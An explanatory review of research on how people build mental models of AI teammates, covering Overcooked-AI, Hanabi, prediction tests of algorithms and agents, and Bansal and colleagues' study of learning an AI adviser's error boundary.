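# How People Learn an AI Teammate's Habits and Failures Through Repeated Play

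## What is there to learn about an AI teammate, and where has it been studied?

People who repeatedly play or work with the same AI agent learn how it behaves and adjust their own behaviour to it. Researchers have observed this in a simple cooking game. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) paired people with AI agents in Cramped Room, a small kitchen where two cooks make onion soup and carry it to a serving area. Some of the agents always delivered soup by moving one step right, then one step down, then serving. They kept to this route even when the human player was blocking it by standing in the top right corner, although they could have taken a slightly longer one (down, right, down, serve). Players learned this and stayed out of the way.

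Carroll and colleagues offered this as a qualitative observation and called their interpretation speculation, so we can't infer from it how many players noticed the route or how quickly. It is still an example of the kind of learning at issue, because the players noticed a pattern in the agent's behavior and moved their own cook accordingly. Nobody had told them about the route, and the agent did not change.

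A person's working picture of an agent is usually called a mental model. The person uses it to predict what the agent will do and when it will fail. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that people build these models from a limited number of interactions and with limited memory, so the models may be wrong in places. People may also base their models on different information from the AI's. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a medicine when the hospital's software has no record of it.

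### Habits, conventions and error boundaries

A mental model can include several kinds of knowledge, one of which is knowledge of an agent's habits. A habit is a regular way of acting that the task does not require. The delivery route in Cramped Room is a habit, since both routes end at the serving area. Knowing an agent's habits helps a person decide where to stand, what to pick up and when to wait.

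A convention is a shared way of acting or signalling that works only because both partners follow it. Driving on the left, for example, is no better than driving on the right, but everyone has to use the same side. To learn an agent's convention, a person has to learn what its actions mean, which can be harder than learning what it tends to do. An agent in a card game might point out red cards whenever it wants its partner to play the second card in their hand. The partner may see this many times and still not realize what it means.

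People can also learn an AI teammate's error boundary, which is the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a program that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital but is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who knows this can make up their own mind about those patients and follow the program for everyone else.

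In practice the categories overlap. The short delivery route saves a step when the corner is empty but blocks the kitchen when someone is standing there, so whether it is a harmless habit or a failure depends on the partner. Separating the categories is still useful because researchers have mostly studied them in different settings: habits in the cooking game Overcooked-AI, conventions in the card game Hanabi, and error boundaries in tasks where an AI advises a person who makes the decision.

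### Overcooked-AI

Carroll and colleagues wrote Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 timesteps (the ticks of the game's clock), transfer the soup to a dish and take it to the serving area. Each soup earns 20 points. Both players receive the points, so neither can do well at the other's expense.

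On every timestep a cook can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for example by putting an onion on a counter. In *CooT* (2025), an experiment with several artificial cooks, people moved with the arrow keys and interacted with the space bar. The instructions also told them that two cooks cannot occupy the same spot. A cook standing in a narrow passage therefore blocks it.

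There are five standard kitchens, or layouts.

| Layout | The kitchen | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room for both cooks | The cooks easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is better placed to fill pots, the other to serve | Dividing the work to suit the positions |
| Coordination Ring | A single loop of free squares | Getting round without blocking each other |
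| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes on one side of a counter, pots and serving area on the other | Neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a central counter | Seeing that onions can go over the counter instead of round it |

In Cramped Room, a single cook can do the whole job. Carroll and colleagues estimate that one person working there alone could score roughly 220 points, or eleven soups, in about 1,200 timesteps. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach both the onions and the pots, so every soup requires one cook to pass items across the counter and the other to pick them up. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes that the weaker cook then limits what the pair can achieve. A capable agent can therefore score well in Cramped Room even if its human partner has learned nothing about it,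 but not in Forced Coordination.

Scores from different studies are also on different scales. Many studies use rounds of 400 or 600 timesteps, but rounds in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lasted 2,400 timesteps, or four minutes. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, gave one point per dish instead of 20 and used 45-second rounds.

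According to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, over 700 papers use the game to study zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner one has never met. Almost all of that work is about how to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners, so there is much less evidence on what the human partner learns than the number of papers suggests.

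### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players can see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card in a stack, so a perfect game is worth 25. On a turn a player does one of three things:

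- give a hint, which means naming one colour or one rank and pointing out all the cards in a teammate's hand that match it
- discard a card and draw a new one
- play a card, which succeeds only if it is the next one its stack needs.

The team starts with eight information tokens, and each hint uses one. Discarding a card or completing a stack regains a token. Playing a card that does not fit loses the team one of its three lives. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three scores zero, although much of the research counts the cards it had played up to then.

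Bard and colleagues calculated that a Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints in a game: the eight it starts with, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to specify the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team wants to play, so players read more into a hint than its literal content. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives a typical example, in which some of the 1s are already on the table and a player is told that their leftmost card is a 2. Most people would take the card to be playable, even though the hint didn't include its colour, because they assume a teammate would not otherwise have used a hint on it.

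That is one of many conventions. Others include hinting at playable cards where possible and discarding the oldest unidentified card first. I can also infer something when a teammate gives no hint. If they would normally have warned me about a precious card and have not, I probably do not hold one. Experienced players write their conventions down and agree on them before a game. A player with an unfamiliar agent has no such agreement and must work out the agent's conventions from its moves.

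### AI-advised decisions

The third setting resembles office work more than a game. Bansal and colleagues describe a cycle that repeats with each new case, such as a patient's record. The AI recommends an action, and the person either accepts the recommendation or overrides it, which means rejecting the AI's output and making the decision or doing the work themselves. The person then receives feedback as a reward that depends on their decision, the best possible decision, and the resources used, such as time.

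Here the person makes the final decision and benefits from knowing which of the AI's recommendations to reject. They do not have to anticipate its movements or decode its signals. If their mental model of the AI is wrong, they may follow bad advice or reject good advice.

The person needs feedback to learn this. Without it, they can compare the AI's answer with their own opinion but cannot find out which was right. Many experiments give no feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two combined. The typical study had a single session, a median of 30 cases and no feedback on outcomes. Only ten studies had any condition that included such feedback. Most of the 74 studies can therefore show how people treat advice from an AI whose record they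 cannot check, but not how people learn that record.

The advice can be a conversation rather than just a label. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered each question, discussed it with a language model for up to five minutes, and then answered again. Only some then saw the correct answer.

### Why self-play produces strange habits

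Many of the artificial partners in Overcooked-AI and Hanabi learned by self-play, which means they played with copies of themselves. All the copies share one policy, the rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns points. If an early version happens to go clockwise round the kitchen, its copy gets better at working with a clockwise partner, so going clockwise earns even more points. By the end of training, both copies depend on a direction that was set by accident.

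*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each choose a lever, and they receive 1 point if they choose the same one and nothing otherwise. An agent trained by self-play settles on one lever and its copy does the same, so they score the point every time. An agent from another training run will probably have settled on a different lever, in which case the two score nothing together. Two strangers who choose at random have an expected reward of 1/10.

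If the prize on one lever is reduced to 0.9, strangers do best by both choosing that lever, because it is the only one that stands out. They get 0.9 for certain, compared with an expected 1/9 (about 0.11) if they choose at random among the nine levers still worth 1. Self-play leads agents away from this choice, because an agent whose only partner is its own copy can always get the full point and gains nothing from being easy for a stranger to guess.

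In a real game there are thousands of such choices. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives the example of self-play agents in Hanabi that might use a hint about red to mean "play the second card", whatever the hint literally reveals about the cards. The meaning of such a hint changes from one training run to the next. In Overcooked-AI, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents that used only the top pot in the Asymmetric Advantages layout. Zhang and colleagues compared separately trained self-play agents standing below a pot with an onion in hand. Some preferred to walk left, and others preferred to move up to the pot.

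No human partner helped make these choices, and they often have no reason that a person could work out, so the person has to learn them by watching. What they learn may not help much with the next agent, even one trained by the same method.

Some current agents are not trained through self-play. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write policies as program code, with instructions to cooperate well with partners they had never met. For Hanabi, they could give the models a written set of conventions that human players already use. A person who knows those conventions would have much less to discover about such an agent than about one trained through self-play.

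### Why experimenters keep the partner fixed

When two people play together, each adapts to the other, so it is hard to tell who adapted to whom. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, gave this as a reason for pairing people with programs with known strategies. Their game was *The Mind*, in which two players lay down numbered cards in ascending order without communicating, so a player's main clue to the partner's hand is how long the partner waits.

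A fixed partner is an agent whose policy does not change while a person plays with it. An episode is one complete round, after which the game resets. If the pair's play shifts steadily in one direction over many episodes, the change probably comes from the person, because the agent is not learning.

A fixed partner may still respond to the person. A cook with a fixed policy, for example, can go around someone in its way if the policy prescribes it. Some of the programs in *The Mind* are a borderline case because their rule is fixed but their waiting times are not. After every card, they reset their tempo to a weighted average of the old tempo (70 per cent) and the latest one observed (30 per cent). Their waiting times therefore drift with the person's and keep changing while the player tries to learn them.

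Even when the partner is fixed, a rising score mixes skill at the task with partner-specific knowledge, which is what a person has learned about this particular agent. A newcomer to Overcooked-AI, for example, gets better at steering and timing no matter who the other cook is. One way to separate the two is to bring in a new partner after practice and see how much of the improvement remains. Bansal and colleagues instead had a random rule set the right answers, so participants could not learn to judge the cases themselves and could score high only by learning when the AI was wrong.

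People also need enough time with one agent. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) kept each player with the same partner for 20 episodes. Experiments meant to rank agents tend to rotate them instead. Zhang and colleagues gave people one game of 200 timesteps with each of six agents, and *CooT* had them play seven games with seven different agents in each layout. Rotation is a sensible way to compare agents, but it gives players little chance to get to know any of them.

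### What researchers measure

The studies use four kinds of measure. Team score is what the pair achieves together, such as soups served or cards played. Choices are what the person does, such as which job they take on or whether they override a recommendation. Predictions are what the person says the agent will do, either its next action (action prediction) or whether, or how often, it will get given cases right (failure forecast). Ratings are the person's answers to questions about the agent. For example, Zhang and colleagues asked players to rate each agent from 1 to 5 on how well it adapted to them and how frustrating it was, among other things.

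These measures can give different results. McDonald and Gonzalez recorded how many dishes each partner delivered as well as the total, because pairs can divide the work differently and finish with the same score. A review of the advice literature, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), warns that people can express high trust in a system that agrees with them even when their decisions give no evidence that they rely on it appropriately. Jones and colleagues therefore recorded whether a conversation changed a person's answer, and asked for ratings of the advisor separately at the end.

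Whether people choose to use an AI can also be a poor guide to how accurate they expect it to be. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), people saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then forecast its future correctness from 0 to 100. Someone who has no idea of the answer may sensibly use an AI that they expect to be wrong much of the time.

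## How well can people predict what an agent will do next?

The most direct way to test someone's mental model of an agent is to ask them what the agent will do next. In an action prediction test, the researcher shows a person a state of the game or task, asks which action they expect, and compares the answer with what the agent does.

*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind that used an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. The board had four rows of nine squares, and a player needed four in a row to win. Sixty-nine people with no background in AI watched a blue program play three games against a red one. Before Blue moved, they named the square they expected it to take, gave a reason, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Then they saw the move. Each person made 17 predictions.

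### Two ways to score a prediction

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. It means little without a baseline. Someone who guesses between two options will be right half the time, whereas someone who guesses among 36 empty squares will be right less than 3 per cent of the time. A common correction is

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and guessing would give 50 per cent, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect prediction. A score of 0 means the person predicts no better than guessing, and a negative score means they predict worse.

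The baseline can be a simple rule instead of random guessing, such as always predicting that the agent will repeat its last action. If a cook in Overcooked-AI repeats its last action on 80 per cent of timesteps, an observer using this rule will be right 80 per cent of the time without any idea of where the cook is going. Against that baseline, a person with 84 per cent accuracy has a corrected score of only 0.2.

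Hamid and colleagues used a measure called loss in value because accuracy counts all wrong predictions equally, even though some are closer than others. Blue's neural network estimated the chances of a win, a loss and a draw for every square, and the program scored each square as the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss. If Blue takes a square scored at 0.40, a person who predicted a square scored at 0.35 is off by 0.05, and a person who predicted one scored at −0.20 is off by 0.60. The first person has a much better idea of how the program scores squares. Loss in value is the average of these differences over a person's predictions, so a lower figure is better.

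Loss in value only works if the agent assigns values to its options and the researcher can read them. It is also a poor test of whether someone has learned an agent's habits, because it is close to zero whenever the options are nearly tied, even if the person guessed blindly. If an agent values two routes round a kitchen about equally but always goes left, a partner who expects it to go right will end up in its way. Plain accuracy would count that prediction as a mistake, but the loss in value would be almost zero.

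### What makes behaviour predictable

It might seem that people can predict simple programs and not complicated ones. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that the complexity of the program is beside the point. In their theory, people can predict an algorithm if its behaviour meets three conditions, and not otherwise:

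- *Available*: the idea behind the behaviour comes readily to mind in that setting. People looking at a social media feed soon think of likes. They don't think of counting commas, although anyone could do it.
- *Compact*: the behaviour fits a single idea. "Most likes first" does. "Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views" does not.
- *Aligned*: the person and the algorithm get the same results when they apply the idea. If the designer adds random noise to the like counts, a person who has correctly thought of likes will still make mistakes.

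The researchers tested this on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts, with about 50 people per algorithm. Each person studied a feed for at least a minute without being told what the algorithm was. The feed began with six posts the algorithm had ranked very high and six it had ranked very low. People then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They got feedback after each of the first ten pairs, which were practice, but not during the 30 test pairs.

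People were right 85 per cent of the time about algorithms that met all three conditions and 54 per cent of the time about the rest. Their accuracy was 79.6 per cent for the least predictable of the five algorithms that met the conditions, and 61.6 per cent for the most predictable of the other twenty. The statistical analysis found no significant benefit from meeting only one or two conditions. Two of the five predictable algorithms used the language model GPT-4o to rate posts, one for the quality of the writing and the other for how factual they sounded. Nobody can follow the inner workings of such a model, but people could predict its rankings because their own judgements of good writing were similar to its ratings. People mostly failed to predict the ranking of posts by their number of first-person pronouns, even though it takes only a simple count.

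These accuracies apply to easy comparisons, in which each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and one from the bottom eighth. The design also creates some of the contrast, since nobody can perfectly predict an algorithm that contains random noise. The researchers decided which algorithms counted as available or compact, but they accept that in practice both are matters of degree, and that what is compact for an expert may not be for a beginner.

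Popowski and colleagues did not test game-playing agents. If their conditions also apply to such agents, the delivery route in Cramped Room should be easy to learn, because a player who keeps colliding with another cook will naturally think about routes. A Hanabi agent's habit of hinting at red to mean "play your second card" would be much harder to learn, because the rule is unlikely to occur to a human player, even though it is compact and anyone who knew it could apply it exactly.

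### Matching past cases or working out a goal

People also differ in how they predict an agent's actions from what they have seen. They may look for a similar past case and expect the same action again, or work out what the agent is trying to achieve and what it would do next to achieve it. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared these two methods in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They gave people a policy summary, a small set of example states with the agent's action in each, and asked them to predict the agent's actions in nine states not in the summary.

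The study had 147 participants and two tasks. In one, the agent chose between four drug treatments based on six blood measurements. This task simulated HIV treatment, but the researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that nobody could use medical knowledge. In the other, the agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour carried a fixed reward or penalty. The researchers prepared two summaries for each task. They chose the examples in one to suit a computer model that matches similar cases, and the examples in the other to suit a model that infers the agent's rewards.

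In the treatment task, 78 per cent of people described matching cases, for instance by looking for the bar chart most like the new one, and only one person described reasoning from what a treatment was for. People with the case-matching summary were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those with the other summary and 25 per cent for random guessing. In the grid task, accuracy was 37 to 38 per cent with either summary, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The method people used mattered far more. Those who said they had worked out a goal, such as reaching a blue square, were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those who described matching cases.

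The table applies the baseline correction to these results and to those of Popowski and colleagues.

| What people predicted | Accuracy | Guessing | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed rankings that met all three conditions (Popowski and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Feed rankings that failed at least one | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Treatments, case-matching summary (Lage and colleagues) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
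| Treatments, reward-inference summary | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Moves on the grid, people who inferred a goal | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Moves on the grid, people who matched cases | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The gap between the two groups in the grid task is based on only 31 people, because most descriptions were too vague to classify. These people also chose their own method, so those who looked for a goal may simply have been more careful. The examples held much more information than most people got from them. Given the summary designed for them, the researchers' computer models were right on 67 to 78 per cent of the same test states in the treatment task and 78 to 100 per cent in the grid task. Some people also looked at the wrong features, thinking the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions stated that it went only by tile colour.

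Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, found that people were similarly good at recognising goals. They used a small grid with walls and coloured blocks, where a character could move in four directions, stay put, or pick up and drop a block. They wrote ten scripts for the character, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner, and had ten people act out each script in their own way. Another 25 people watched 20 timesteps of a human player's game and predicted the next five actions. In a further study, people did the same for the scripted agents. Before each prediction, viewers saw three other recordings of the same character.

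The researchers compared the viewers with ROTE, their own system, which uses a language model to write short programs that would explain what it has observed. They found no significant difference in overall accuracy between people and ROTE, though with so few viewers they could have missed a moderate one. ROTE's best version correctly predicted 52 per cent of the scripted agents' actions over several steps and 33 per cent of the human players' actions. Guessing among six actions would get 17 per cent right. People did much better than ROTE at predicting human players who had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE did better on some mechanical routines, such as going up where possible and otherwise down, although people were better at predicting the clockwise patrol.

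Looking for a goal helps only if the agent pursues it in a way the observer expects. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) models this expectation for a robot that had to visit five or six targets in any order. The observer knew the task but not the order the robot would choose. The researchers assumed that people expect something close to the shortest route, so the probability a person gives to a route is proportional to e^(−β × length), where β stands for how efficient the person thinks the robot is. If β is large, the person expects the shortest route and little else, while if it is close to zero, every order seems equally likely.

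In an online experiment, 200 people saw a robot visit zero, one or two targets, then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. The model's estimates of how often people would get the order right correlated closely with how often they did (r = 0.87). The experiment also showed that an efficient robot can be hard to predict. In one layout, the shortest route began at a target that left the order of the last three unclear, because several ways of finishing were about equally short. A slightly longer route began at the other end and left only one sensible order for the rest. People made fewer errors with robots that chose routes of this second kind.

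Many habits of agents trained by self-play are accidents of training. A player who asks why the agent always uses the top pot may infer a goal that doesn't exist. Players can probably predict such habits better by remembering past cases, even though that method did badly on the coloured grid.

### Good predictions from a wrong model

The evidence only partly supports the view, often taken, that a high score in a prediction test shows that the person understands the agent. Popowski and colleagues asked people to describe the algorithm after the test, and rated each description from 0 (no real match) to 3 (a complete match). People with a complete match had predicted correctly 97.5 per cent of the time, and those with a strong match 90 per cent, so people who had found the right idea rarely had trouble applying it. People whose descriptions were entirely wrong averaged 55 per cent.

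Only 133 of the 1,250 people gave a description that strongly or completely matched the real rule, and 125 of them had one of the five algorithms that met all three conditions. That is about half of the roughly 250 people who had those algorithms. The paper's figure for this share, 61 per cent, does not fit its counts. People who had these algorithms still predicted with 85 per cent accuracy on average, so many must have predicted well with a model that was partly or wholly wrong. Across all the algorithms, 8 per cent of participants scored 80 per cent or more with a description that had little or nothing to do with the real rule.

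People could predict the rankings without knowing the real rule because features of the posts were correlated. In every pair drawn for the likes algorithm, the post with more likes also had more replies, retweets and views, so a person who believed that the algorithm counted retweets would always answer correctly. One participant ranked the shorter post higher and was right 87 per cent of the time, although the real rule was a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others had near-perfect scores on an algorithm that counted first-person pronouns. They had noticed that posts 15 to 17 days old tended to rank low.

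Such a model works only while the features are correlated. Someone who believed in retweets would be confidently wrong about a post with many retweets and few likes. To find out which rule someone has learned, a researcher has to include cases where the possible rules give different predictions, and a random sample of ordinary cases may contain none. The same problem arises with a teammate. A player may believe that a cook avoids the top corner when it is really avoiding the player, and both beliefs predict the same moves as long as the player stands in that corner.

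Feedback did not reliably correct people's wrong mental models either. More than 50 people said they started with one simple idea, got some practice questions wrong, and then added more features. They ended up with lists, such as views, retweets, the date and whether the post mentioned Trump or Biden, and rarely said how the items combined. Hardly any result could contradict such a theory, because some combination of the features would always fit. People also kept returning to the obvious features. Among those whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44 per cent believed that it used them.

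### Good descriptions and poor predictions

The opposite can also happen. Hamid and colleagues showed each participant one of two versions of a screen explaining Blue's reasoning. Both had charts of Blue's scores for the squares. The redesigned version also gave the exact percentages and listed the five squares that Blue had scored highest on its previous move. Participants made predictions and also described Blue's flaws and behavior. They gained points for correct statements, such as that Blue ignored its opponent's moves, and lost points for incorrect ones, such as that it was learning.

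People with the redesigned screen averaged 129 points for their descriptions, compared with 109 for people with the original screen. But their predictions were no better and may have been worse, with an average loss in value of 0.126 against 0.113. The ninth move of the first game may explain why. Blue took a square that was not on the redesigned screen's list of five, because Red's last move had changed the position. Twenty of the 34 people with the original screen predicted this move, but only 8 of the 35 with the redesigned one did. People with the list were about twice as likely as the others to choose a square from it. They had correctly learned that Blue goes for high scores, but the scores they used were out of date.

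The evidence for both differences between the groups is weak. The difference in descriptions was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.049), and the difference in predictions was not significant (p = 0.089). The points also depended on how often a person made a correct statement, so people who wrote more could earn more. Blue was also slightly different in the second game because the researchers had changed the amount of random noise in it. The results do not establish that better descriptions go with worse predictions, but they also do not support the idea that a person who can describe an agent well can predict what it will do.

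Hamid and colleagues compare the difference between describing an agent and predicting its moves to the difference between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. A person may know that Blue ignores its opponent and still be unable to work out which of 36 squares it will prefer on a given board, because that takes practice at predicting. Predicting is probably more useful than describing in a game like Overcooked, where players have no time to reason from general facts, but describing could be more useful for someone who has to brief a colleague about a system.

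### What players say while they play

People write descriptions after playing, when they may have tidied up their ideas. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) had people think aloud while playing a cooperative word-guessing game with an AI. From what the players said, the researchers identified three parts of a mental model: how the agent behaves in general, what it knows and doesn't know, and what leads it to a particular response.

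An action prediction test mainly measures the last of these, and only by its result. Suppose three players in a game of this kind each see the agent make a strange guess after a hint. One might decide that the agent has never come across the word, another that it has forgotten an earlier hint, and the third that it takes hints too literally. All three might predict another bad guess next time, but the first would give up on the word, the second would repeat the old hint, and the third would look for a more literal one. Researchers can tell these beliefs apart by listening to the players, but not from their prediction scores.

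In a larger study, Gero and colleagues had people play the game and then answer a survey about the agent. Players who won more frequently estimated its abilities more accurately. This is one of the few results here that connect a mental model to success in joint play, but it does not establish which causes which. Knowing what the agent can do should help a player choose hints, but a player who is good with words will also win more and see more of what the agent can do. The researchers also concluded that people need to study how an agent behaves, not just know the technology behind it, to form a good mental model.

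Thinking aloud may change how people play, since putting a plan into words takes time and attention. It also misses whatever people know but cannot express. For example, the players who kept out of the way in Cramped Room may have learned to do so without consciously noticing that the other cook always goes right and then down.

### Watching an agent and working beside it

Almost all of these numbers come from people who only watched. Participants in the feed study looked at rankings, those in the board game study watched two programs play each other, and those in Jha's and Lage's studies saw recordings or still examples. Their predictions had no effect on what the agent did. Hamid and colleagues list this among their study's limitations and cite earlier research in which results from such stand-in tasks did not carry over to real decisions.

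The players in the word-guessing game were an exception, and so were the participants in a second experiment by Fisac and colleagues, which used physical robots. A person steered a small toy robot while an autonomous robot worked through its targets. The person had to clear the target they thought would be third in the autonomous robot's sequence, so they could help only by predicting its plan. People did the task more effectively with a robot that planned its route to be easy to predict than with one that took the shortest route, and they preferred working with it. Prediction therefore affected the joint work, but the advantage came from how the robot planned. The experiment did not test how people's predictions improve as they get to know one robot.

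Players might predict an agent's actions less accurately than observers do. An observer can take their time and give the agent their full attention, often after being told to work out what it is doing. A player in Overcooked-AI has to steer a cook, watch the pots and predict their partner all at once. But players can experiment in ways observers can't, such as standing in the agent's way to see whether it goes round them. They also need to predict only the actions that affect their own work.

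It is still unclear how these advantages and disadvantages balance out. To measure this, researchers would have to let people play many episodes with one fixed partner, pause occasionally to ask them to predict the partner's next action, and compare their answers with those of people who had only watched the same episodes. None of the studies described here did this.

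## Which patterns of failure can people learn?

Someone who works with an AI adviser sees its recommendation and has to predict whether it is right. The difficulty depends on which cases the AI gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose two programs each misread one document in ten. One misreads everything handwritten and nothing printed, so its users soon learn to check the handwritten documents. The other misreads documents at random, so even years of use would not help anyone predict which ones.

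Bansal and colleagues designed a game to find out which kinds of error people can learn. They first described errors formally so they could vary one property at a time.

### The error boundary as a function

Let h be an AI that takes a case x, such as a patient's record, and returns a recommendation h(x). Its error boundary is a second function, f, which takes the case and the recommendation and returns true if the recommendation is right and false if it is wrong:

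f(x, h(x)) → {true, false}.

The error boundary is different from the AI's decision boundary, which separates cases that get one recommendation from cases that get another. A hospital program might recommend extra care for everyone over 70 and be wrong mainly about people who take a particular drug. Its decision boundary would then depend on age, and its error boundary on whether the patient takes the drug.

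The person's mental model is a function of the same kind, m(x′) → {true, false}, where x′ is the case as the person sees it. It returns true when the person trusts the AI to get the case right. In a fuller version, m could return a probability and also depend on the AI's stated confidence.

Bansal and colleagues thought three properties would affect how easily people learn f.

*Parsimony* is how simply one can state the boundary. The researchers wrote each boundary as one or more conjunctions, which are sets of conditions joined by "and". "The AI is wrong about young patients with low blood pressure" takes one conjunction of two conditions. "The AI is wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and about old patients with high blood pressure" takes two conjunctions, so it is less parsimonious.

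*Stochasticity* is randomness in the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else, its error boundary is not stochastic. If it gets 10 per cent of those young patients right, the boundary is slightly stochastic. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why this happens in real systems. Keeping a model's general rule simple may mean getting some unusual cases wrong. The outcome may be partly random, or depend on something nobody recorded. The person may also not see the feature that matters. For example, if a program fails on small circles and the user cannot see how big the circles are, it will seem to fail on circles at random.

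*Task dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each case. More features mean more boundaries to consider. Suppose each feature has two values, and a person knows that the AI fails on some combination of two conditions. That person has 12 possible combinations to consider when there are three features, and 40 when there are five.

### Marvin and the assembly line

In the game, objects came down an assembly line and the player had to decide whether each one was defective. An AI helper called Marvin gave a recommendation. The player could accept it or press a "compute" button, which always produced the right answer. Because a random rule decided which objects were defective, the only thing players could learn was when to trust Marvin.

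| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents.

This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.8, so accepting pays only when Marvin is right more than 80 per cent of the time. The threshold depends only on the stakes, and equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If a mistake cost only 4 cents, accepting would pay whenever Marvin was right more than half the time.

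With these payoffs, players earn more if they know the boundary. Suppose Marvin fails on all small circles and nothing else, and a quarter of the objects are small circles. Marvin is right 75 per cent of the time, below the threshold. A player who always accepts loses an average of 1 cent per object, and a player who always computes earns nothing. A player who computes for small circles and accepts otherwise earns an average of 3 cents per object.

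Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for each version of the game. People may notice some features more readily than others, such as colour before size, so the researchers gave different workers equivalent boundaries. For example, one worker's Marvin might fail on red squares and another's on blue circles.

### How workers found the boundary

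Workers' average regret, the gap between what they earned and what someone who knew the boundary would have earned, fell over the rounds. It was highest early on and in rounds where Marvin was wrong, since accepting a wrong answer cost 16 cents, while computing when Marvin was right cost only 4. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, adds that regret reached zero for most users.

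One worker's choices illustrate how the learning went. Objects had three features, and Marvin failed on every small circle. Early in the game, the worker lost money by accepting a wrong recommendation and soon began to override Marvin on small red circles. They kept accepting recommendations about small blue circles, which cost them more money, until they learned to override those too. Then they accepted a wrong recommendation about a small red circle, even though they had learned to override those first. They began to treat all small circles alike only after that mistake. They made most of their mistakes before round 45, in roughly the first half of the game, and by the end they chose correctly every time.

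Bansal and colleagues call a mental model like "small red circles" over-fitted, because it misses some of the cases where the AI fails. An over-generalized model includes too many cases. A worker who decided that Marvin failed on all small objects would override its correct answers on small squares. Early on, a worker has too little evidence to rule out either mistake. A single failure on a small red circle is consistent with seven rules: red objects, small objects, circles, any pair of these conditions, or all three together.

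These faults have different consequences in the game. A worker with an over-fitted model loses 16 cents whenever Marvin fails on a case the model misses, and can see from the loss that the model is wrong. A worker with an over-generalized model forgoes only 4 cents each time they use the compute button when Marvin was right. They may also find this fault harder to notice, because the button pays 0 whether Marvin was right or wrong. People who learn from their earnings may therefore correct models that are too narrow but keep models that are too broad. The researchers did not report how many workers ended the game with each kind of model.

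They also inferred this worker's beliefs from the worker's choices. The worker may have gone back to accepting on a small red circle because they had forgotten the lesson or clicked too quickly, rather than because they had a theory about colour.

### More conditions and more features

Workers earned less when the boundary had two conjunctions, such as "red squares and small circles", than when it had one. They also generally earned less when objects had more features. Both results fit the researchers' expectation that complicated boundaries are harder to learn.

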